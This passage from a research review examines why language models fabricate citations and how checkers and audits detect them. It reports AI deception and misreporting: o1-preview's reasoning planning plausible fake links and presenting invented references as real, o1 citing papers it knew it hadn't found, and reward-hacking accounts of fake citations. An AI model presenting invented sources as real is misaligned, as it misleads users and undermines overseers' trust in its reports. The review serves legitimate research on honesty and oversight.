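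| Model | Prose | Form with a way out | Form with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Nine open-weight models, average | 91% | 94% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 is the clearest case of a format causing fabrication. In prose, it almost always said that it had no information about the replies, but it invented some every time the form required an answer. The open-weight models already fabricated in 91% of prose answers, so the form could not raise their rate much. Haiku 4.5 avoided fabricating by refusing to fill in the form and explaining why in prose, which is honest but would break a program that expected a completed form.

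Usman added an instruction not to infer people's feelings. It had worked well in prose in earlier tests, but with required fields it made no difference for four of the six models.

The type of field mattered too. In another set of inputs, about customer support calls that nobody had transcribed, GPT-5.5 chose a mood for the customer in all 20 trials, because the form offered only a fixed list of moods. Another field asked for a quotation from the customer and accepted any text. In all 20 trials, GPT-5.5 wrote there that no quotation was available.

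A DOI field usually accepts any text and can often stay empty, so a model can write "n/a" or leave the DOI out, as models did in the tests of scholarly references. A schema that requires a DOI in the correct format would rule out both of these honest responses. Usman's result suggests that such a schema would probably lead models to invent more DOIs, but Usman didn't test identifiers, and nobody seems to have measured this.

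Some software enforces the schema by blocking every token that would break it. *ExtractBench* (2026), a test of how well models extract data from documents, points out that a model working from a prompt alone can skip a difficult field or leave it empty, but cannot do so when the schema is enforced. When Usman enforced the schema on five open-weight models, all of them fabricated in every trial, even though the schema still allowed "insufficient evidence" as a value.

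Giving a model the option to decline can also work less well when its output format is enforced. In *Repair, Not Improvement*, Lee (2026) had three small models choose a software tool for a task, or answer "None" if no tool was suitable. Restricting the models to a one-line choice from a list that included "None", rather than letting them answer freely, clearly reduced correct "None" answers in four of six combinations of model and language, by up to 29.5 percentage points. It didn't clearly increase them in any. Part of the loss came from cutting the answer off after one line rather than from the list.

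Enforcement seems to do much less harm when the information is available. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) compared three models with and without enforcement, and the share of correct values changed by between −0.7 and +3.3 percentage points. The danger is therefore greatest when a field requires a value that the model doesn't have, as is usual with a half-remembered reference.

### Signs that a model can tell

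A fabricated reference looks less like an honest mistake if the model has some internal sign that the reference is false. Naboulsi looked for such a sign with a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Naboulsi trained the probe on 2,294 real and fabricated citations written by the final version of the smaller Llama model, then tested it on 2,293 citations from answers to other questions.

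The probe's *AUROC* was 0.886, meaning that if we picked one fabricated and one real citation at random, it would rate the fabricated one as more likely to be fake 88.6% of the time. A similar classifier based on question difficulty scored only 0.522, close to the 0.5 expected by chance, so the probe wasn't just detecting hard questions.

Naboulsi's main planned test used a different probe, trained to separate true from false statements on general subjects. It scored 0.947 on such statements but 0.434 on citations, within the range of scores from probes trained on randomly shuffled labels. If the model has a general internal signal for falsehood, this probe didn't detect it in fabricated citations.

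The successful probe may also have relied on ordinary features of the text. Naser trained a classifier only on features of the references' text, such as the number of authors, the year and the length of the title, and it scored 0.876 on the same measure. The two studies used different citations, so the scores aren't directly comparable. But a model's internal activity while writing a citation also reflects the citation's words, so the probe could have picked up similar clues, and its success doesn't establish that the model represented the references as false.

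### Reasoning that planned an invented reference

Written reasoning gives more direct evidence in a few cases. OpenAI (2024) reported some of it in the system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks) for o1-preview, one of the first models to write out long reasoning before answering. OpenAI had GPT-4o read the reasoning and answers for 102,443 artificial prompts and flag signs of deception. In 389 responses (0.38%), the reasoning contained evidence that the model knew its answer was incorrect. OpenAI called these "intentional hallucinations" and said they mainly occurred when the prompt asked for references that the model couldn't check without internet access.

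In one example, a user who had been discussing brownie recipes asked for more references. The model wrote in its reasoning that it couldn't retrieve real web addresses and so "should format plausible ones". It then listed twelve references with links and descriptions, without telling the user that it had made up the links.

By December the problem was much rarer. OpenAI (2024), in the system card for the full version of o1, counted 43 intentional hallucinations in a sample the same size as the earlier one, or 0.04% of responses. Again they came mainly from requests for references. In one case the reasoning suggested that the model knew it couldn't find any papers, but it cited four anyway.

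These rates cover prompts of every kind, most of which don't ask for references. If one prompt in a hundred did, the September figure could represent more than a third of those requests. OpenAI doesn't give that breakdown. GPT-4o was 92% accurate on a small test set, but that is weak evidence of how many of its flags were correct when it flagged fewer than 1% of responses.

The brownie example has also led to disagreement about what the model knew. *Why is o1 so deceptive*, a discussion on the Alignment Forum, opens by arguing that the model must have understood that the user wanted real references. A reply points out that the website in the first link exists and has many brownie recipes, and that GPT-4o, when questioned, treated the address as real. o1-preview may therefore have guessed an address that it expected to work. That's possible for a well-known site with predictable addresses,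 but the reply's evidence comes from a different model. And whatever o1-preview expected of the links, it didn't tell the user that it couldn't look them up.

Later system cards contain related measurements, but the available figures don't show how many of the models' false statements are invented references. OpenAI had GPT-5.6, released in July 2026, answer messages from real ChatGPT conversations and compared its behaviour with GPT-5.5's. This method, which OpenAI calls deployment simulation, suggested that GPT-5.6 would conceal uncertainty about 10% less often. OpenAI described the rate of fabricated facts as very low, but acknowledged that the model used to identify them had relatively low precision. Anthropic reports that its Mythos 5.1 model was more willing than its other recent models to assert claims it knew to be false when a developer instructed it to.

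### Incapacity, incentive or deception

When a model fabricates a reference, it is nearly always partly because it can't recall the right one, since a model that could would have little need to invent one. Poor recall also explains why fabrication was more common for recent papers and little-cited works. But because a model's memory doesn't change with the prompt, poor recall can't explain why the same models, asked the same questions, fabricated far more when the prompt requested citations and far less when it allowed them to express uncertainty.

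Incentives can explain those changes if post-training taught the models that answers with sources earn approval. The evidence for this is indirect. Most of the rise in fabrication came before preference training, and the predicted concentration on little-cited works didn't appear. Ordinary instruction-following would produce much the same results, because a model that has learned to do what users ask and can't check sources will supply fake ones whenever it runs out of real ones, even if its training never specifically rewarded fakes. Naboulsi accepts that the study can't rule out this explanation. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to train copies of the same model with rewards that differed only in whether someone checked the citations.

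Deception requires more than either of these, because the model would have to represent the reference as false while presenting it as real. The o1 examples come closest, but even there OpenAI found no sign of any aim beyond satisfying the request. For most invented references, we have no evidence of how the model represented them. "Compliance without knowledge" describes the typical case better. It also fits the finding that one sentence permitting uncertainty removed most fabrication about works that don't exist.

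## What an automatic check establishes, and how well checkers perform

Software can test a reference without any information about the model that wrote it. *Identifier validation* means automatically checking an identifier's format, its existence in a registry, and its match with the description beside it. Some false references pass each check, and none of the checks shows whether the source supports the claim.

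| Check | What it requires | False references that still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Format | The string alone | Any invented identifier with the right shape |
| Check digit | The string and a formula | One random string in ten |
| Existence | The registry | Real identifiers that belong to something else |
| Match | The registry's record and the description | Near-copies of real titles, and real works that don't support the claim |
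| Support | The text of the source | Claims that the reader or the software misjudges |

### From format to support

A format check compares a string with a pattern, which for a DOI is "10.", a registrant code, a slash and a suffix. Models nearly always get the format right, so the check catches mistyped and cut-off strings more often than invented ones. For example, the invented citation for *Varghese*, 925 F.3d 1339, would have passed.

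ISBNs also have a check digit, which DOIs, PubMed numbers and docket numbers lack. To calculate it, multiply the first twelve digits alternately by 1 and 3, add up the results, and find the digit that brings the total to a multiple of ten. For 978-0-306-40615-7, the sum is:

9 + 21 + 8 + 0 + 3 + 0 + 6 + 12 + 0 + 18 + 1 + 15 = 93

The next multiple of ten is 100, so the check digit is 7. The formula catches every error in a single digit, because changing one digit never changes the total by a multiple of ten. It misses some swaps of adjacent digits. For example, exchanging the 6 and the 1 in 40615 gives 978-0-306-40165-7, where the sum is 83 and the check digit is still 7.

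The check digit in an ISBN is designed to catch typing errors and works less well against invented numbers. A random thirteen-digit string passes the check one time in ten, and a model that can calculate the check digit will produce numbers that pass every time, whether or not a publisher has issued them.

An existence check looks up the identifier. For *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) assembled 2,526 reference entries. Some were genuine, and the rest each contained one of fourteen kinds of error, mostly introduced by altering real entries. On the 1,119 entries used for the main results, a checker that did little more than look up each DOI caught 21.8% of the false ones. Some false entries had a real DOI taken from another paper, and others had no DOI to look up. Only 46% of the genuine entries had a DOI.

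A match check compares the registry's record with the reference, and someone has to decide how close is close enough. Abbonato (2026), in *CheckIfExist*, describes a free tool that searches Crossref and, if the result is poor, also searches two other databases, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. The tool counts the single-character changes needed to turn one title into another:

similarity = 1 − (number of changes ÷ length of the longer title)

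In Niimi's test, GPT-4.1 merged "Generative adversarial nets" and "Generative adversarial networks", two separate papers by the same group. Without spaces, the titles have 25 and 29 letters, and four insertions turn the first into the second, so their similarity is 1 − 4/29, or 86%. The tool's scoring treats titles that are more than 80% alike as a probable match, so only the year and journal would show that a reference had confused the two papers.

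A higher threshold would reject more of the genuine references that have a typing error or a missing subtitle. Naser's cut-off of 80 out of 100, for example, rejected many genuine references.

Abbonato's tool also compares authors. If the title matches but the authors don't, it subtracts from the title score half the amount by which the author score falls short of 100. A reference with a perfect title and one correct author out of four would score 100 − 0.5 × 75 = 62.5, before further deductions for names that appear in no record. A checker that compared only titles would score the same reference 100. It would miss invented co-authors, which are among the most common errors when models work without search.

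Checking whether a source supports the claim it is cited for requires the source's text. Kim and colleagues leave this check out of their benchmark, and most reference checkers don't perform it either. *In re Rimstat*, the real bankruptcy case misused in *Varghese*, would fail this check but pass every other one in the table.

### How full the registry is

An existence check is less useful when more of the possible identifiers are already assigned. PubMed numbers run in sequence from 1 to a little over 40 million, with few gaps, so a random number in that range nearly always returns a record. Even a random eight-digit number does so about one time in three. This is why, in the test of 26 models, a model could attach the number of an orthodontics paper to a study of fat tissue and the heart.

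DOIs can be much sparser. Crossref has over 140 million registered works, according to Abbonato. If publishers made each suffix from eight random characters, drawn from a set of 32, there would be about 1.1 trillion possible suffixes. Even if all 140 million works shared one prefix, a random suffix would match a real work only about once in 8,000 tries.

The difference between PubMed numbers and DOIs matters most when many references are invented. Suppose that 35% are invented, that every genuine identifier resolves, and that an invented PubMed number resolves 95% of the time. Among the references whose PubMed number resolves, 34% are still invented, so the lookup barely reduces the share. If the invented identifiers were DOIs with random suffixes, the share would drop below 0.01%.

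Real DOIs fall between these extremes. Many publishers assign DOIs in patterns, and changing the end of MDPI's s18020479 to 480 probably gives the DOI of the next article in *Sensors*. Models also don't choose DOIs at random. A model may attach a DOI it memorised for one paper to another, and that DOI will always resolve. Reporter citations and docket numbers are as densely assigned as PubMed numbers, so checking them is of little use without also comparing the case names.

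### When most references are genuine

*Precision* is the share of the items flagged by a checker that really are fabricated. It depends on the checker's accuracy and on how common fabrication is in the material:

precision = (d × p) ÷ (d × p + f × (1 − p))

Here p is the share of references that are invented, d is the share of invented references the checker catches, and f is the share of genuine references it wrongly flags. Suppose d is 95% and f is 1%. The table shows the results for 100,000 references.

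| | 0.3% invented | 35% invented |
|---|---|---|
| Invented references | 300 | 35,000 |
| Inventions caught | 285 | 33,250 |
| Genuine references | 99,700 | 65,000 |
| Genuine references flagged | 997 | 650 |
| Precision | 22% | 98% |

Both rates are realistic. Zhao and colleagues estimate a rate close to 0.3% for arXiv and PubMed Central. In the test of 26 models, 35.3% of the responses from 2026 models named a paper that the researchers couldn't find. The same checker would therefore be nearly always right about a model's unedited answers but wrong about most of the published references it flagged.

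Reducing false alarms improves the checker's precision much more than catching more inventions does. If the checker caught all 300 inventions in the first column, its precision would rise only from 22% to 23%. To reach 90% precision where 0.3% of references are invented, it could wrongly flag at most about one genuine reference in 3,000.

*CiteAudit* tested eight checkers on a set of generated errors, where 41% of the references were false, and on a set collected from real manuscripts and scholarly records, where 14% were. In both sets, Gemini 3 Pro caught 75% of the false references and wrongly flagged 14% of the genuine ones. Its precision still fell from 79% in the first set to 46% in the second, because false references were rarer there.

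### Three audits of published papers

Researchers who audit the literature face this problem on a very large scale, and three groups have dealt with it in different ways.

Zhao and colleagues searched for each title in an index built from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, which left 4.9% unmatched. They then used GPT-4o-mini to remove strings that weren't academic references and to re-extract garbled titles, which reduced that to 1.54%, and searched Google Scholar for the rest. A title that was still unmatched could be an invention or a genuine work that the databases had missed, and they avoided judging individual references.

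The unmatched share had been fairly stable until late 2022, and Zhao and colleagues base their estimate only on the excess since then. If the share rose from 1% to 1.4%, for example, calling every unmatched reference invented would be wrong five times out of seven, but subtracting the old rate would give a reasonable estimate of 0.4%. This method can't show which references are invented.

By August 2025, the excess was 0.21% of references on the biology preprint server bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv, and 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts working papers in social science and law. The estimate of 146,932 invented references in 2025 assumes the trends continued for the rest of the year.

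The estimate also assumes that nothing else made references harder to match after 2022. If databases had become slower to index new papers, for example, the excess would include genuine works. Zhao and colleagues found similar results in several alternative analyses, and the excess was larger in subfields whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing (a correlation of 0.44). They consider their figure a lower bound, because a real title with invented authors or a wrong DOI counts as a match.

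The invented references were also spread across many papers, with a few in each. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to a tenth of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. A checker that flagged only obviously bad reference lists would miss most of the invented references.

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, who also led the test of 26 models, and four co-authors instead tried to identify individual fabrications in 2.5 million open-access biomedical papers from January 2023 to February 2026. Their research letter appeared in *The Lancet* in May 2026. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes the method. The researchers looked up each reference's identifier in PubMed or Crossref and compared the record with the reference. They filtered the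 mismatches to remove false alarms, then searched for the remaining titles in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. They classed a reference as fabricated if no database had its title, and as an ordinary reference error if the work existed but the identifier was wrong. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), they used AI to separate fabrications from differences in formatting, such as shortened titles.

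The audit flagged 4,046 references in 2,810 papers as fabricated. In 2023, about one paper in 2,828 had at least one flagged reference. Two years later it was one in 458, and in early 2026 one in 277. The researchers estimated their precision at 91%, which implies around 360 of the 4,046 were genuine.

That precision is remarkable given how rare the fabrications were. The audit checked 97.1 million references, so it wrongly flagged about four in every million. The hypothetical checker with a 1% false-alarm rate would have flagged nearly a million genuine references. The audit's filters must have been very strict, and strict filters usually discard some real fabrications too. Practical Neurology points out that the researchers didn't estimate what share of the fabrications they caught, so the number discarded is unknown.

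A comparison with Zhao and colleagues suggests that the audit missed many fabricated references. CIDRAP reports a rate of 51.3 per 10,000 papers for the end of 2025, which appears to count fabricated references. With about 39 checked references per paper, that is roughly 0.013% of references, about a twentieth of Zhao and colleagues' 0.27% for PubMed Central a few months earlier.

Much of the gap probably comes from which references each group checked. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, compare the two studies and note that the Lancet audit verified only references with a DOI or PubMed number. Practical Neurology says the audit excluded references without PubMed identifiers, which would be narrower still. More than half of the fabricated references in Seifi and Seyfi's test had neither a DOI nor a PubMed number. Publishers also often add identifiers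 when preparing a paper, and would rarely find one for a work that doesn't exist. The true rate is therefore probably well above the Lancet figure, though it could be below Zhao and colleagues' estimate if some of their excess has other causes.

*Testing Our Foundations*, the audit of the computing-education literature, relied on people for the final decision. Its software compared 113,588 references from papers published since 2021 with the records of the ACM, which publishes the papers. The researchers ended up with 464 candidates. In 225 of them, the title matched a real paper but the authors didn't. The other 239 named a computing-education venue, but their titles matched nothing in the ACM's records or Semantic Scholar. After repeated manual searches, the researchers confirmed only 30 of the candidates (6.5%) as hallucinated.

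Thirteen of the 30 appeared to be entirely invented. The other 17 combined a real title with false details, including at least some invented authors. These 17 are misstated references, which the audit's written rule seems to exclude because it requires that no valid publication record exist. The coders evidently applied the rule to the whole reference, not just the title. A title-only search, like Zhao and colleagues', would have passed all 17.

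The rejected candidates show why checkers raise false alarms. The researchers classified 828 references whose authors seemed to differ from the ACM's record. In 229 cases, the printed paper was correct and the ACM's data was wrong or incomplete. One file had split the surname "Chesñevar" into "Ches nevar". Another 188 were acceptable variants, and 150 were committee reports that people cite in many ways.

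### How accurate the checkers are

Abbonato's paper doesn't include an accuracy test, but Badalova and Mayr ran one on *CheckIfExist* and four similar tools. They used 104 references from three documents and had found by hand that 33 of the references were invented or otherwise faulty. *CheckIfExist* caught 31 of the 33 but also flagged 34 of the 71 genuine references. RefChecker caught 32 and wrongly flagged 36. HalluCiteChecker, which flagged the fewest references, flagged 20 genuine ones and missed 15 faulty ones.

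Of the 33 bad references, 26 came from one document, so the exact rates could easily differ elsewhere. But even the lowest false-alarm rate, 28%, is far too high for checking published papers. If 0.3% of references were invented, fewer than one in a hundred of the references flagged by any of these tools would be invented.

*CiteAudit* used much larger test sets and counted a reference as false if any essential detail was wrong. Its results also depended heavily on the material:

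| Checker | Genuine references flagged, generated set | Genuine references flagged, real-world set | Precision, generated set | Precision, real-world set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CiteAudit*'s own system | 4% | 5% | 95% | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14% | 14% | 79% | 46% |
| GPTZero | 17% | 47% | 74% | 20% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 48% | 100% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 26% | 42% | 32% |

GPT-5.2 flagged none of the 3,586 genuine references in the generated set, where the entries came from clean bibliographic files, but nearly half of the genuine references in the real-world set. *CiteAudit* argues that its generated errors resemble real ones because GPTZero caught 72% of the false references in both sets. That comparison leaves out the genuine references, where GPTZero's false alarms almost tripled in the real-world set. A test on clean entries can therefore make a checker look much better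 than it will be on an ordinary manuscript. *CiteAudit*'s own system did best on both sets, but the same team built the system and the test.

Kim and colleagues tested language models that judged references from memory, models that could search databases, and their own rule-based program, bibtex-updater. In the table below, "false" covers every kind of error in the benchmark. The last three columns are calculated from the two before them.

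| Checker | False references caught | Genuine references flagged | Precision if 0.3% are false | If 2% are false | If 35% are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOI lookup | 21.8% | 4.3% | 1.5% | 9% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, from memory | 47.6% | 5.0% | 2.8% | 16% | 84% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, from memory | 90.6% | 15.4% | 1.7% | 11% | 76% |
| GPT-5.1, from memory | 83.7% | 41.1% | 0.6% | 4% | 52% |
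| GPT-5.1 with database searches | 96.7% | 47.8% | 0.6% | 4% | 52% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, from memory | 91.1% | 70.2% | 0.4% | 3% | 41% |
| bibtex-updater | 82.0% | 5.1% | 4.6% | 25% | 90% |
| bibtex-updater, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.0% | 3.7% | 7.5% | 35% | 94% |

Kim and colleagues consider 2% a realistic rate for conference submissions. At that rate, five out of six flags from the best independent checker would be false alarms. Kim and colleagues don't rank bibtex-updater against the others, because they developed it alongside the benchmark and the tool may do worse on errors it wasn't designed for.

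Database searches helped GPT-5.1 catch more false references, but they didn't reduce its false alarms. Kim and colleagues found that it tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no match. If three databases each lacked 10% of genuine papers, and the gaps were independent, flagging every paper missing from at least one would wrongly flag 27% of genuine papers. Flagging only papers missing from all three would wrongly flag 0.1%. Real gaps overlap, since an obscure journal may be missing from all three, so the second policy would wrongly flag a larger share than that in practice, but still far less than the first.

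The two-stage system in the last row avoids the problem by using bibtex-updater for the clear cases and sending only the uncertain ones to a language model. It has a lower false-alarm rate than either Sonnet 4.6 or bibtex-updater alone.

Models that check references from memory also tend to flag real but unfamiliar papers as invented, because of the same weakness that leads them to invent references. GPT-5.1's false-alarm rate rose from 41% to 76% on papers from 2024 and 2025, most of them too recent for its training data.

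Which checker performs best also depends on how a false reference is defined. When Kim and colleagues counted flags on real works with wrong details as false positives, bibtex-updater alone overtook the two-stage system.

### A database check against human labels

In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi first used bibliographic and legal databases to classify each citation as real, fabricated or unverifiable. On a sample of 50, the results matched Naboulsi's own labels only 46% of the time. The database check often couldn't distinguish a nonexistent work from one missing from the databases. Naboulsi then had a language model search the web for every citation the databases hadn't confirmed, and agreement rose to 96%.

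A high score was easy to reach on that sample because 88% of the citations were to real works, so a checker that called everything real would have scored 88%. On 150 citations chosen to include more fabrications, the combined system's weighted accuracy was 72%, compared with 55% for calling everything real. It caught 78% of the fabricated citations, and 78% of the citations it flagged were in fact fabricated.

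Database confirmation was the least reliable part of the check, though most people would trust it. Of 20 citations that the databases had confirmed as real, only 12 were. The language model had never examined the citations confirmed this way, so Naboulsi had it recheck 6,852 of them. That recheck produced the higher of the study's two sets of fabrication estimates.

After its first 16,500 judgments, the language model also began calling more citations fabricated. The share rose from 37% to 49% and stayed there, although the mix of citations was almost the same. Naboulsi couldn't establish why. Similarly, when Kim and colleagues retested Claude Opus 4.7, its false-alarm rate rose from 7.2% in May to 15.4% in September. A checker that depends on a company's hosted model can become less accurate even if nobody changes the checker.

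### Repairing references instead of flagging them

A checker that finds the right record can use it to correct the reference. Rao and Callison-Burch tested this on reference entries written by three models for 931 papers. Their tool takes an identifier and fetches the publisher's record through a server run by Zotero, a reference manager, with Crossref as a backup. In the two-stage version, the model searches and writes an entry as usual, then revises it against the fetched record.

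This raised the share of fully correct entries from 50.9% to 78.3%, and the share of correct fields from 83.6% to 91.5%. The revision made things worse in 0.8% of cases. When the same models could instead call the same tool while they were still searching and writing, the gains were smaller and things got worse in 4.8% of cases.

All 931 papers were real, so the experiment measured how well lookup repairs misstated references and did not test invented ones. An invented reference has no correct record to fetch, and a search for its title might return a similar paper. When Rao and Callison-Burch used the tool to compile their answer key, 54 searches for medical papers returned a record with a different title, even though the papers were real. They had a rule for rejecting such records, but an author who accepted one would replace an invented reference with a real one that may not support the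 claim.

### Genuine works that checkers can't find

Most false alarms come from real works that the software can't find or match. Abbonato notes that Crossref may lack preprints, regional journals and older publications, and that OpenAlex covers more non-English work but has uneven records. Zhao and colleagues report gaps for specialised publications and for fields whose references leave out titles. Books are especially hard to check because these databases mainly index articles, and many older books have neither a DOI nor an ISBN. A historian citing Polish monographs from the 1950s would probably get many more false alarms than a computer scientist.

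CourtListener also lacks some unreported state decisions, which no official reporter has printed, so Naboulsi left state courts out of the study. The language model had no access to CourtListener, even for federal cases. It settled nearly half of the legal citations with a single search and classified 90% of those as real. One search can easily confirm that a case with that name exists without confirming that the volume and page belong to it. The citation for *Petersen v. Iran Air* had three numbers from three other cases, an error that such a search would miss if the name were real.

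Paywalls can prevent a checker from verifying a citation. In the recheck of 6,852 citations, the model couldn't judge 3.6% of the medical ones, compared with 2.2% of the other scientific ones, partly because publishers' sites blocked its access. Rao and Callison-Burch's tool returned a valid record for at least 95% of the versions it looked up in materials science and quantum computing, but only 49% in medicine. They attribute the lower rate in medicine to paywalls.

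Errors can begin before the search. Software has to find each reference in a PDF and split it into authors, title and journal, and a misplaced line break or accent can prevent a correct match. Badalova and Mayr list these extraction errors among the main causes of mistakes in the tools they tested.

*Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026), a re-audit of reference lists in AI survey papers, tries to separate these causes automatically. It labels an unmatched reference a broken link if its DOI leads to an error page, a parsing problem if the best match in the databases scores at least 25%, and a probable invention if the best match scores lower. These labels are useful for sorting references but don't establish the cause, since an invented DOI also leads to an error page. An invented title made of common phrases from its field could easily score above 25%, and a genuine book that no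 database lists would score near zero.

Databases can also list works that don't exist. Google Scholar creates entries for works that appear only in reference lists, and Zhao and colleagues found that a growing number of these entries don't match any real publication. Their own method counts a title as real if several papers have cited it consistently, so it will eventually accept an invented title that enough authors copy. Crossref is less exposed to this problem because it adds a work only when a publisher registers a DOI for it.

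## Whether identifier checks can serve as oversight of AI systems

Overseeing an AI system means checking its output without relying on its word. A user who asks a chatbot whether its references are real is still relying on its word, but one who looks up the DOIs is relying on Crossref. The case for treating identifier validation as oversight has six premises:

1. The check is cheap and doesn't depend on the model that wrote the reference.
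2. A failed lookup is strong evidence of invention.
3. An invented identifier is a sign that the rest of the text is unreliable.
4. The check stays informative when models can use the same lookup or train against it.
5. The registry lists only real things.
6. Somebody acts on the result.

Some uses of the check don't need all six. A check used as a *filter* only has to keep invented references out of a brief or a paper, whatever the rest of the text is like. A check used as a *measure* has to show which models are more honest. A check used as a *training signal* rewards a model for references that pass, so it has to keep working even when the model learns to do anything that gets the reward.

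### Cost and independence

Looking up a citation costs almost nothing. The Decoder's *Hallucinated references are passing peer review at top AI conferences* reports that the web version of *CiteAudit* checks up to 500 citations a day for free.

Following up failed checks takes more time than running them. Naddaf and Quill (2026) report in a *Nature* feature, *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, that GPTZero screened more than 700,000 citations in submissions to ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, and flagged 9,000 for people to check. The students who annotated *HalluHard* took about five minutes per claim. At that pace, checking the 9,000 flagged citations would take 750 hours, while reading the sources behind all 700,000 would take about 58,000 hours.

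A Crossref lookup doesn't depend on any language model, because a record exists only if a publisher registered the DOI. But many checkers, including GPTZero's, use AI to search for the cited work. A model that checks references without looking them up tends to reject real papers it hasn't memorized.

The dependence grows when the check tests whether the cited source supports the claim as well as whether it exists, because the judge is then usually another language model. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026), which compares models for this job, cites earlier findings that such judges favour longer answers and their own output. The first premise therefore holds best for the simplest checks.

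### What a failed lookup proves

A lookup can fail because the reference is invented or because the registry has a gap. Tay ran 100 references from two academic search tools, Consensus and Undermind, through a checker. It matched 93 to real records, 14 of them with small errors, and flagged the other seven. All seven were real works, mostly with a missing DOI or a title that had changed between versions. The sample contained no invented references, so any flag would have been a false alarm.

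*Nature*'s journalists did better by ranking suspicious papers first. They screened more than 4,000 publications from 2025 with Grounded AI, a company that sells citation checks. Its software scored each publication on how many serious faults its references had and how closely those faults resembled typical AI errors. The journalists then checked the 100 worst by hand. They found at least one reference to a work that didn't seem to exist in 65 of them. Another 13 remained unclear, partly because they cited regional journals in languages other than English. The journalists cleared the other 22, so at least a fifth of the flags were wrong even among the highest-ranked papers.

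A failed lookup also doesn't show who invented the reference, unless the reference was taken directly from a chatbot's answer. People made up references before chatbots existed, and Naddaf and Quill describe how authors who use a model only to format a reference list may not notice that it has reworded titles or changed DOIs. A failed lookup in a manuscript is a good reason to ask the author for a copy of the source, but it is not enough by itself to justify a penalty.

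### Whether invented references predict other errors

Checking identifiers would be a much stronger form of oversight if an invented reference were a sign of other faults in the text, and there is some evidence that it is. Zhao and colleagues examined 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected. By August 2025, about 2.2% of the references in these manuscripts were invented, 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. The moderators don't systematically check reference lists, so they presumably rejected most of these manuscripts for other faults.

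Inexperience could explain both the faults and the invented references. On arXiv, last authors whose papers contained invented references had published 62.1% fewer earlier papers than last authors on comparable papers.

Zhao and colleagues also found that when an invented reference names a real researcher, it tends to be a prolific and highly cited one. The genuine references in the same papers were also more likely to be by such researchers than the references in similar papers without fakes. A model may therefore have chosen many of the genuine references too, but that doesn't make the sentences that cite them wrong.

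Publishers treat fake references as a warning. Chris Graf, Springer Nature's research-integrity director, told *Nature* that such references usually reflect broader problems with the content, though some authors have traced them to innocent causes such as a translation tool. According to Tay, Springer Nature retracted a machine-learning book after failing to verify 25 of its 46 references, and said it no longer had confidence in the book's reliability.

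A single fake among many real references is weaker evidence, but more common. Practical Neurology reports that 91% of the affected papers in the Lancet audit had only one or two fake references. A paper in the *International Dental Journal*, for example, cited a garbled version of a preprint by Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist who studies fabricated papers. One of the paper's authors blamed a language model's suggestion and said the error didn't affect the conclusions.

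Invalid references can become more common as unsupported content becomes less common. Davis and Mahmoud (2026), in *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, had four AI systems write 36 academic-style documents under different prompts. Documents written under stricter citation requirements had more invalid references, while those written without them more often had unsupported content. The sample is small, but someone who judged the documents by their references alone could have trusted those with unsupported content.

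We can learn much more from finding a fake reference in a paper than from finding none. Suppose that a fifth of all papers contain AI text that nobody checked, that a tenth of those papers contain a detectable fake, and that one in a thousand of the others does. A paper with a fake then has a 96% chance of containing unchecked AI text, while a paper without one still has an 18% chance, barely below the initial 20%. *HalluHard* shows the same problem in GPT-5.2's answers with web search, which had few bad references but many unsupported claims.

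Researchers don't seem to have run the most direct test, which is to give one model many questions under the same prompt and compare how often ordinary sentences are wrong in answers with and without an invented reference. Until someone does, it is reasonable to read a document more carefully after finding a fake reference, but not less carefully after finding none.

### Models that can use the check themselves

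Academic search tools already build the check into their writing process. In the design that Tay describes, the software labels each paper it retrieves, and the model cites papers only by those labels. A script then checks that every label in the draft belongs to a retrieved paper and sends the draft back if one doesn't. Ordinary code then replaces the labels with full references, so the model never writes an author's name or a DOI.

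This prevents nearly all invented references, but a reader learns almost nothing by looking up the references, because they will nearly always pass. The model can still attach the wrong label to a claim, or overstate what the right paper found. In Onweller and colleagues' test, the cited sources supported fewer of the models' claims as the models searched more, although the links kept working. Search can still help overall, as it did for Claude Opus 4.5 in *HalluHard*.

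*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* argues that preference training rewards answers that look well supported, and that most training pipelines don't check citations because checking takes a lot of work. Looking up an identifier is the easy part of checking, so it is an obvious addition to the reward. Several groups have tried similar rewards, mostly on *search agents*, which are models that search repeatedly before answering.

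*DR Tulu* (2025) gives part of its reward for citations that exist in the collection of retrieved text:

existence score = cited labels that match a retrieved snippet ÷ all cited labels

An answer scores 0.75 if one of the four snippets it cites doesn't exist. A model trained on this score alone could get full marks by citing one real but irrelevant snippet. *DR Tulu* therefore adds a language-model judge, which gives each cited claim 1, 0.5 or 0 points depending on whether the snippets support it fully, partly or not at all. An uncited claim gets no points if the judge classifies it as needing a citation.

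*InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026), which trains models to write peer reviews and replies to them, also has to discourage padding. It rewards a model when its in-text citations match the reference list, but penalises it for citing each source more than 3.5 times on average. It limits the number of sources, typically to between two and five.

Even a strict existence check can accept a real passage that the model never retrieved. *HERALD* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) found this gap in a training reward that rejected non-existent citations, and closed it with a stronger penalty for citing anything outside the search results. Training with that penalty made citations slightly more accurate, but the model cited unretrieved passages no less often. Only 18 of 58,368 training attempts triggered the penalty, which gave the model little to learn from.

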